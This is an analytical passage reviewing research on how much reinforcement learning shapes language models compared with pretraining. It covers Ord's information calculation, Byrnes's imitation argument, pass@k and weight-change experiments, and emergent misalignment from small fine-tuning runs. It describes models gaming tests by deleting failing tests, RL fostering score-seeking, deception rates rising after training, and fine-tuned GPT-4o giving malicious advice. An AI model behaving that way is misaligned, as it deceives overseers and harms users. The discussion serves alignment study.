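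Toby Ord published the calculation behind this version of the objection in 2025, and Steven Byrnes built on it in 2026. Neither concluded that RL is harmless. Ord wanted to know how far scaling up RL could take AI, and Byrnes thinks RL is already making models behave worse.

### Ord's calculation

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how many bits of information a model can receive per token in pretraining and in RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more.

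In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after each prediction. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so each correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information. The actual amount is lower because some tokens are much more common than others and the preceding text often makes the next one predictable. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone would receive about 11 bits per token. Ord thinks a real model receives about 3 for most of pretraining.

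In RL on tasks that a program marks as passed or failed, the model receives one result per episode. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has made a similar argument, gives a formula for the average information in that result. If the model passes with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit if the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits if it passes one time in ten and 0.08 bits if it passes one time in a hundred. A model that passes 99 times in a hundred also gets only 0.08 bits, which is a problem for developers who want to make a fairly reliable model very reliable.

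Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for models like o1, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and a later version used 23,000. Such an episode yields at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 160,000 times less than the maximum of 16 bits for a pretraining token. Agents need longer episodes. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, let o3 use about 16 million tokens of input and output on each task in one of its test suites, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output.

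| Tokens per episode | Pretraining advantage at 3 bits per token | Pretraining advantage at 16 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |
| 10,000 | 30,000 times | 160,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 3 million times | 16 million times |

Ord estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining. The gap is somewhat larger per hour than per token, because each RL token takes 8N operations instead of 6N and the chips are less busy during RL. At utilisation rates of 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, a 30,000-fold gap per token becomes a 100,000-fold gap per GPU-hour.

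He checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. The parameters would take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. The match is weak support, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, and the space a parameter takes up is only an upper limit on the learned information it stores.

RL's share of training information can be far smaller than its share of compute, as it was for R1-Zero. The model's 5.3 million RL episodes, at 1 bit each, supplied less than a megabyte. Its base model's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, supplied about 5.5 terabytes, or 8 million times as much. But RL used roughly 0.4% as many operations as pretraining.

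The information argument also weakens the forecasters' reply about harder tasks. Longer episodes raise RL's share of compute, but they lower the information in each token, so RL's share of the information need not grow. Cotra's effective horizon length reflects the same fact, since it measures how much data a model must process before it is possible to tell whether a change to the model helped. She inferred that long tasks might take enormous amounts of compute, whereas Ord concludes that models learn little from the compute used on them.

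### What Ord concludes about breadth

Ord warns against reading too much into the ratio, because it compares two upper limits and a model may fall short of either. A developer can also score partial success, and a reward written as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also more useful than others. A model nearly always benefits from finding out whether it succeeded at its task, but gains very little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

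Ord still has to explain why RL has worked so well. His best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. Earlier RL systems fit this description. DeepMind's agents reached superhuman skill at Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another, and its superhuman Go system couldn't play noughts and crosses. With GPT-3 and GPT-4, users kept finding abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. He expects fewer such surprises from RL.

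Ord applies the hypothesis only to abilities, and it is doubtful that it extends to dispositions. If it did, a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks might cheat on those and behave well everywhere else. But a disposition can be both simple and general. "Do whatever scores best" takes few bits to express and applies to every task. Whether a model learns that rule or many separate tricks depends on how training generalises, which we can't infer from the number of bits.

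### The estimate of 99.9%

A participant in a forum discussion put the same idea in terms of tasks. The discussion was about whether to think of current models as text predictors with some extra training or as RL systems that started from a text predictor. The participant proposed counting how many separate tasks a model gets at each stage. In pretraining, every prediction is a small task with its own result. In RL, the participant guessed, the model makes about 1,000 predictions for each result. If RL takes a share s of training, the two stages supply equal numbers of results when

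s / 1,000 = 1 − s

which gives s = 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. RL would therefore have to take 99.9% of training to shape a model as much as pretraining does, and passing 50% would mean little. With episodes of 100,000 tokens, the figure would be 99.999%.

The participant thought this estimate too high, without saying why, and offered it only as a starting point. InstructGPT's results suggest that it is much too high as an estimate of influence on behaviour. GPT-3 made 300 billion predictions in pretraining and InstructGPT's RL training used 256,000 episodes, which is more than a million predictions per episode. Yet labellers rated the models higher after RL than before it, and RL also raised the scores on questions designed to elicit falsehoods. If influence on behaviour followed that count, labellers could hardly have told the models apart.

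The count treats every result as equally influential, but the trillionth token of web text mostly repeats what the model has already learned. Another participant raised the simpler objection that companies' models differ noticeably in personality and write better code than one would expect from imitating their training text. Training after pretraining must account for much of this.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

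In July 2026 Byrnes argued that language models still get their abilities mostly from imitative learning (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning) and much less from RL with verifiable rewards. He doesn't deny that this RL matters, but he compares it to an elephant in the room and imitative learning to Mount Everest.

His argument about information starts with Ord's and Patel's calculations. He writes that if RL took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that it would then account for 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights) were drastically different.

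He also counts "bits of selection", where each doubling of a model's chance of completing a task is one bit. Suppose a randomly initialised model has a chance of about one in 10¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises it to one in 1,000, and RL raises it to nine in ten. Pretraining then supplies about 322 bits and RL about 10. Byrnes made up these numbers, but pretraining does seem to supply far more bits than RL for any task that requires fluent language, because random text is almost never fluent.

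For dispositions, however, the last 10 bits may be the ones that matter. Suppose a base model deceives its user in 0.1% of the cases where it would gain from doing so, and RL raises that to 90%. Pretraining still supplied nearly all the bits, since it taught the model language and what deception is. But someone deciding whether to trust the model would care almost entirely about the change that RL made. Byrnes similarly says of abilities that going from 0.1% to 90% is a big deal in practice.

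### What readable reasoning can show

Byrnes's second main argument is that the readability of chains of thought is evidence that RL has changed current models much less than imitation has. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and imitating human writing makes it readable. RL with verifiable rewards generally scores only the result, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and the reasoning should drift towards whatever works best. A model that RL had thoroughly transformed might reason in a jumble of words and fragments from many languages. Current models' reasoning can be odd, but people can mostly follow it.

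R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which fits the idea that RL pulls models away from ordinary prose. But DeepSeek disliked the result and fine-tuned R1 on readable examples before applying RL. The argument is weaker if developers intervene like this, because the readability of a model's reasoning then partly reflects their efforts and is less informative about how much RL has changed the model.

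A commenter objected that readable text can hide new ways of thinking. Mathematicians often say they grasped an insight before they could put it into words, yet they still write it down in familiar terms. A model's reasoning might likewise be compressed, incomplete or misleading even if every sentence made sense. Byrnes agreed that RL could add some new methods of thought without making the text unreadable, but he claimed that it couldn't have transformed the model completely. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the same person as an expert many years later, whose notes would baffle the teenager even where they were written in words.

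That answer works fairly well for abilities, because advanced mathematics needs new concepts, but badly for goals. A model that plans to delete a failing test so that its program appears to pass can describe the plan in plain English, using concepts any programmer has. Readable reasoning may help people catch such a plan, but it gives little evidence that RL didn't make the model more inclined to adopt it.

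### Why Byrnes does not find the small share reassuring

Byrnes ends with what his claim implies for alignment, and his conclusion is nearly the opposite of the objection's. His rule of thumb is that AI behaves ruthlessly if it gets its abilities from RL, because RL reinforces the pursuit of a high score by any available means, and behaves roughly like the people it imitates if it gets them from imitation. Imitation can also produce bad behavior. Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, was notoriously unstable, and Byrnes believes Microsoft trained it without any RL. But he sees a human kind of craziness in Sydney and a more single-minded kind in recent models.

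He thinks imitation gives language models some niceness, which RL gradually dilutes. He allows that developers can limit the damage, for instance by inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave without permission. He doesn't know how fast RL dilutes the niceness. But if models are still mostly products of imitation, and this comparatively small amount of RL has already caused obvious problems, he thinks much more RL would be a bad sign.

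So Byrnes accepts that RL supplies a small share of what a model learns, but he rejects premise 2, the claim that a small share can't change dispositions much. This is compatible with his earlier remark that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others, since favouring the wrong patterns may be enough to change dispositions. His rule of thumb is the weaker part of his case. Cheating on tests shows that RL can produce some score-seeking, but not whether more RL would make a model ruthless in general or only better at the tasks it trains on.

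### How many bits a goal takes

A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the most direct reply to the information argument. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts that hardly matter for alignment, such as which pastry a particular Norwegian bakery is known for. Goals and general methods of reasoning matter far more, but may take little information to specify. The commenter pointed out that one can write a complete RL training program in about 500 lines of Python.

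The arithmetic supports the commenter. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 500 lines contain 160,000 bits, while R1-Zero's episodes could supply 5.3 million bits. Choosing one goal from a list of a million takes only 20 bits. If a base model can already continue text as many different characters, as in the simulator view, RL may need very few bits to make one of them the default.

Both calculations assume that the base model already contains the parts, since twenty bits are enough to select an entry from a list but not to specify everything on it. The calculations also assume that the bits go towards changing the goal, whereas most of R1-Zero's rewards probably went towards improving its mathematics. The comparison therefore shows only that the limit on how much information RL can provide is far too high to rule out a change of goals.

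Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies some of the goals as well as the facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and once the model can use tools, the same prediction can lead to an action. But he broadly agreed with the commenter, and said he couldn't work out from first principles how quickly RL would dilute a model's niceness.

This exchange implies that the share of a model's information that comes from reinforcement learning has little bearing on the forecasts. Someone could know that 99.99% of the bits in a model came from pretraining without knowing which of its dispositions reinforcement learning had changed.

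### Why developers pay for RL

Another commenter asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their compute on RL if it is so inefficient. A company should move compute towards whichever stage gives the larger improvement per dollar until both give the same improvement. If it settles on 80% pretraining and 20% RL, the last dollar spent on RL must be worth about as much as the last dollar spent on pretraining.

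Byrnes answered that RL changes the model only slightly but greatly improves it at things the companies care about. If they could get the same change by imitation, they would, because it would take much less compute. When another model already reasons well, they do this by training their own model on its output. But a company that wants the best model in the world has no better model to copy, so it uses RL. Byrnes also revised a heading in his post. He had written that a GPU-hour of RL should contribute far less to a model's *capabilities* than a GPU-hour of imitation, and he changed this to say that it conveys far less *information*.

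That correction concedes a lot, since the amount of information a company gets from training no longer indicates how much the model improves. A further comment explained why the two can differ. In pretraining, the reducible part of the prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. After a very large pretraining run, even an inefficient alternative can therefore be a better use of additional compute. RL may also save human effort, because writing a program to check a mathematical answer is usually easier than writing out a full solution.

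Spending is still poor evidence about dispositions. Companies pay for RL because it improves scores and sells products, and it could do that without changing a model's broader aims. But the spending does rule out a version of premise 2 on which RL changes little that matters.

### One result, thousands of tokens

The information argument seems to imply that an episode with one bit of reward can only nudge a model. This is a mistake about how RL updates work. In outline, the update for one episode is proportional to

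A × Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

Here ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a token more probable, and A is the episode's advantage. In an episode of 10,000 tokens, the sum has 10,000 terms. A multiplies all of them, so this one number sets their shared sign and scale, and the update can change the probability of every token.

Byrnes's step from 0.01% of the information to 0.01% of the weight changes doesn't follow, as another of his commenters pointed out. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, but it determines whether a long stretch of text is reinforced. Similarly, if a developer tossed a coin to decide whether to train a model on a book of a million tokens, the toss would carry one bit, but the training that followed might change the model as much as any other million tokens would. The commenter suggested that, as a first approximation, one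 might expect an RL token to change the weights about as much as a pretraining token does.

That approximation probably goes too far the other way. The model generated the episode itself, and the terms in the sum cancel out when averaged over everything it might have generated, without regard to reward. Only the part that differs between better and worse attempts remains. A large share of any single update is therefore noise, and a large update need not mean that the model has learned much. How far RL moves a model's weights has to be measured, and several experiments have found that it changes them sparsely.

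The ceiling on information limits how many different models training can produce. If the starting model, the prompts and all random choices are fixed, ten pass-or-fail results can lead to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different models. But the ceiling doesn't limit how far those models can be from the starting model, or how differently they can behave.

### Millidge on why few bits can be enough

Two days after Byrnes's post, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge published *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. He had at first agreed with reasoning like Ord's, and RL's success puzzled him. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces strong gains in just ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

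His explanation is that the two stages provide different kinds of information. Pretraining rewards the prediction of every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds. For that task, most of pretraining's information is noise, which can obscure the useful part. A pass-or-fail result carries little information, but all of it is about success. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly suggested that if only one pretraining bit in 1,000 concerns something developers want, RL could recover a factor of up to 1,000.

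As evidence, Millidge compares RL with repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts. The fine-tuning gets more bits by this count because it has a target for every token, yet he reports that it works less well. He concludes that the objective makes the difference. But for a single update on fresh attempts, imitating the successes and ignoring the failures is the same calculation as RL with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. RL's advantage in practice must therefore come from something else, perhaps from also making failed attempts less likely or from collecting new attempts after each update. This weakens his explanation of that result, but not the broader point that bits aimed at a task matter more than bits about everything.

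Research on RLHF has met a similar puzzle. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that passing people's preferences through a reward model can only lose information compared with training the language model on them directly, yet using a reward model gives the best results. The paper explains this by the smaller set of possible behaviours that RL has to search. Judging a reply is often simpler than writing one, so a simple reward model can fit the preferences. RL then considers only behaviour that scores well under some simple reward model, and this smaller search needs less data. The paper compares two ways of fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure RL against pretraining, but its result is another case where counting bits gives the wrong prediction.

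Millidge accepts that RL provides too few bits to teach a model language from scratch, and that it needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, for example, a model's performance in pretraining largely predicted its performance after RL. Developers prepare the model for RL with mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which it learns to predict text similar to the behaviour they want. RL then has to move the parameters only a short way, in a very precise direction.

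Millidge notes in a footnote about large models that a small change in the parameters can still change behaviour a lot. In another footnote he sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong, but the forecasts are about that possibility. If the few bits of information RL provides are precisely targeted at raising a flawed score, the precision that makes RL useful also makes it efficient at teaching the model to exploit the flaw.

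### The limit that remains

RL's information share may rise, because pass-or-fail results aren't the only signal available. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned to match the move probabilities produced by its own search. This gave it hundreds of bits per game, according to a reader's comment on Dwarkesh Patel's site (which calls the program AlphaGo). Comparable methods are used with language models. DeepSeek-V4 learned to match the probabilities its specialist models gave each token, and Cursor trains Composer to behave as if it had received a hint. Such methods can pass on what a model learned from RL or from a hint at far more than one bit per episode. Ord's ratio applies to plain pass-or-fail RL and would be much too high for these later stages.

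One version of premise 2 still holds for plain RL. A small amount of information can't produce a disposition that requires knowledge or behavior the base model lacks. If RL had to teach a model what deception is, what its developers want and how computers work, a few million bits would be far too few. If the base model never behaves in a certain way, RL has nothing to reinforce. And if it behaves that way once in a million episodes, a run as long as R1-Zero's would include only about five examples.

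This premise is too narrow to support the objection. Base models can already continue text about deception, ambition and long-term planning. For the forecasts to hold, RL would therefore mainly have to make these existing patterns more frequent and join them together, which may take few bits of information. A persistent goal that guides a model through weeks of work could be an exception, if base models contain only fragments of it. Experiments on whether RL creates new abilities are relevant to that possibility, while experiments in which brief fine-tuning changes behaviour far outside the training tasks are relevant to Ord's idea that what RL teaches stays narrow.

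## Experiments on how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base

RL might only make some of a base model's existing abilities more reliable, or it might build new ones. Researchers have mostly tried to find out which by giving the base model many attempts at problems the RL-trained model can solve.

### The pass@k test

In a pass@k test, a model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success,

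pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. So pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds by default, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. The tasks were mathematics, programming and questions about images, and the RL used verifiable rewards. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

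Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table compares the base model with the same model after 450 steps of RL.

| Problems | pass@1, base | pass@1, after RL | pass@256, base | pass@256, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
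| Omni-MATH, held out | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the model better at finding solutions already within its reach and slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. This supports a narrow version of premise 2 (that a small share of training can't change dispositions much), namely that RL can't add anything the base model lacks. But a disposition is what a model tends to do, so pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is a better guide to it than pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell a little. If RL made a rare form of cheating four times as common, a pass@256 test might show no change.

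### Were the base models guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model to four of six. Luck is less of a concern for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by chance.

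These samples are small. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), later work found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change how the two models compare.

The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after RL. On the full AIME, the base model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

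Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own more typical ones, and they infer that the base model could have written those solutions. However, an average can hide a single unlikely choice. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the repeated attempts are much better evidence.

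The test can detect new abilities. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on solutions written by R1, the new model beat its base model however many attempts the two were allowed. R1 was trained partly by RL, so abilities that RL strengthened in one model can be new to another model trained on its output.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*, an Nvidia study of prolonged RL. They reported that RL could find "genuinely new solution pathways entirely absent in base models" if it ran for long enough on unfamiliar kinds of task. They trained their model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

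The variety of the training problems, as well as the length of training, may explain the disagreement. If each step in Yue and colleagues' run used one batch of 128 problems, the model saw each of its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Its pass@256 on held-out problems fell from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450, so repeating the same problems narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Cotra's scenario also relies on varied tasks.

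*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its starting model on several tasks, including graph colouring, which requires colouring points so that no two connected points share a colour.

| Version of the task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL model, 1 attempt | Attempts at which the starting model reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 100% | 64 |
| Hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 |
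| 15 points | 10% | 100% | 512 |

On these versions, RL turned an occasional success into a nearly certain one. A version with 20 points looks more like a new ability, since the starting model scored zero with one attempt and with two, while the ProRL model solved 88% at the first attempt. But the starting model also scored low in its first few attempts on tasks where it eventually reached 100%, so two failed attempts don't show that it lacks the ability.

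ProRL also started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on R1's output, so it was not strictly a base model. The experiment therefore measures what more RL added to a small model that had already learned from a larger model's RL.

### Twenty steps in a row

Byrnes was not convinced by ProRL, though he said he had only skimmed the paper. He imagined a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves the problem with probability

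0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

No one could run enough attempts to see the base model succeed. If RL raises the chance of getting each of the 20 steps right to 95%, the model solves the problem with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a pass@k test, RL would appear to have created a new ability, when it had only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take.

The change would also look sudden, because at 80% per step the model would still finish only about 1% of the time. The graph-colouring results fit this account, since colouring 20 points probably takes the same method as colouring 15, applied for longer.

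An experimenter could test Byrnes's explanation by giving the base model a correct solution up to some point and measuring how often it gets the next step right. If it succeeds about 10% of the time at every point, the explanation is right. If it never gets past a certain step, RL has added something.

Byrnes is reasonable not to call this a new kind of thinking, but the distinction matters less for the forecasts than it seems to. An agent that finishes a third of its 20-step jobs can do things its base model almost never could, including carrying out harmful plans. If RL can join fragments this way, the absence of complete long-term plans in a base model's output is not very reassuring.

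### Following single moves in chess

In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published experiments on small models trained on chess games and puzzles. Because every chess position has a limited set of legal moves, they could estimate the probability a model assigned to the correct move before and after RL.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, even though only a complete, correct solution earned a reward. These opposing changes help explain why pass@1 rose steadily with RL while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell.

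Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but a model that gives a move a 4% probability will play it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Their result therefore shows that RL does more than increase the probability of the model's most likely moves, but it doesn't show that RL can find moves the model would never have tried.

The models also improved more at choosing moves than at looking ahead. During RL they considered more alternatives at each point, but the maximum depth of their search hardly changed, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. Planning over many steps is the part of Cotra's scenario that needs the most RL, and it improved slowly in these runs. The models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger ones may do better.

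### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues designed the chess study mainly to vary the compute in both pretraining and RL, which would be far too expensive with large language models. They took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and saved copies at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy the same supervised fine-tuning and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on 1,480 puzzles kept out of training.

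Over the range they studied, the results roughly followed

pass@1 after RL = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

L is the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, C is the RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount and rises as the error falls. The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. Longer pretraining therefore raised both the score at a given amount of RL compute and the gain from adding more.

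In the chess experiments, the same RL run had more effect after longer pretraining, even though RL made up a smaller share of training compute. The RL-to-pretraining ratio is therefore a poor measure of RL's influence, at least for chess. This bears on whether premise 2 should be about that ratio or the absolute amount of RL.

The result may not hold for dispositions. Human games already contain many good moves, so pretraining and RL push a chess model in much the same direction. If RL instead rewards behaviour that is rare or disapproved of in the pretraining text, longer pretraining might make that behaviour harder to instil.

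The best division of compute also shifted towards RL as the total budget grew. For the smallest of the four models, RL's share of the combined compute at the best-performing points rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues also used their formula to predict the best model size and training at each budget. In those predictions, RL's share rose from about 20% (an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 0.25) where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% (a ratio of 0.39) where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

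The trend counts against premise 3, the prediction that the share will stay small, because developers of the most capable models have the largest budgets. By contrast, the best ratio never changed in the simple model used earlier to examine Ord's argument.

The percentages themselves can't be applied to frontier models. The largest pretraining budget in the study was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of GPT-3's, and all the pretraining was on chess, whereas a language model learns about many things that a given set of RL tasks never uses. The best split also depends on how performance is measured. For pass@16, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL, so a developer who wanted a model to find at least one good answer among many would give RL a smaller share of the compute.

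To check their chess findings elsewhere, Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied RL to copies saved at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. As in chess, copies with longer pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and RL, but they did not work out how best to split compute between the two for the language model.

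### How many weights change

Byrnes suggested comparing a model's weights before and after RL to see how much it had changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues had already done this with published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, and the figure for R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

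The share of weights that stayed the same depended much more on the source of the training text than on the penalty for drifting from the base model. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. They attribute this to the model needing little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write.

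The figures are partly a result of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size can disappear in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, the stored value may take up to 26 steps in the same direction to change, although the training software keeps a more precise copy in the meantime.

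Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a threshold that depends on each weight's size and found that RL left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged. ProRL's long training left only 38% unchanged, while shorter runs from the same starting model left 54% unchanged for mathematics and 46 to 53% for code. More RL seems to change more of the weights, although ProRL's tasks were also more varied. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

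Changing a small share of a model's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that differ in R1-Zero come to about 94 billion, more than half as many as GPT-3 has. Those changes produced R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across nearly all of a model's layers. The changes to each layer's weight matrices had almost the highest possible rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions.

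Training also doesn't need to make such complex changes to be effective. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that RL restricted to rank-one changes could match full training. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-one change to it can be described with 8,192 numbers. Such a change can alter every weight in the table, while ordinary RL may leave most of them unchanged. The two can still produce equally good models, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how differently a model behaves.

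The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes findings that a base model and its RL-trained version assign almost the same probabilities at most points in a response. But each token depends on the earlier ones, so a different choice at one point can change everything after it. For example, an agent that decides to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program may write ordinary code from then on.

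### Newer tests and larger runs

Some newer work suggests that the method of RL matters as well as the amount. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) repeated the pass@256 comparison and found that models trained with ordinary RL scored slightly below their base models on average, while models trained with RL on problems near the limit of what they could solve scored above their base models. This agrees with the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that RL mainly sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

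Most of these experiments use small runs. If each step used one batch, Yue and colleagues' 450-step run had about 460,000 episodes, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's. R1-Zero, which appears in the weight comparisons, is an exception, but a single measurement of its weights doesn't show whether it gained new abilities. A commenter on Byrnes's post asked whether anyone had given a 2026 frontier base model 1,000 attempts at current programming or mathematics problems. Outsiders can't run this test on most closed models because the developers don't release the base models.

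Experiments on mathematics and code are also more likely to find that RL adds little, because the pretraining text contains so many worked examples. None of these experiments tests whether RL changes a model's honesty or its willingness to cheat; other researchers have studied that with small fine-tuning runs. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might take a model beyond its base if the model could act in an environment, see the results and try again, instead of submitting a single answer. Agents like Composer already train this way, and so does Alex in Cotra's scenario.

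## Small fine-tuning runs that changed behaviour broadly

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published a version of their paper. The result is strong evidence against premise 2, the claim that a small share of training compute can't change a model's dispositions much, but it is not evidence about RL, because the model only learned to imitate written examples.

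### The insecure-code experiment

In each fine-tuning example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the fine-tuned model told a bored user to try random expired medications, and how its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. On a short list of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

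Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with the user in the examples asking for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Both groups of models stayed well behaved. The change therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it, and not on the flawed code alone.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each area again had 6,000 training examples, and the models were tested on 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power did not count. Every set of bad advice had a larger effect than the insecure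 code, and good advice had no effect. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong.

The compute can only be estimated roughly, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's pretraining data. Suppose that the examples averaged 500 tokens, that the model went through them once, and that pretraining used 10 trillion tokens. Both stages cost the same per token, so the ratio of compute is the ratio of tokens:

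(6,000 × 500) / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.00003%

If the examples were four times as long and the model went through them ten times, the figure would still be 0.0012%. InstructGPT's RL episodes came to about 0.2% of pretraining, which is over 150 times as large.

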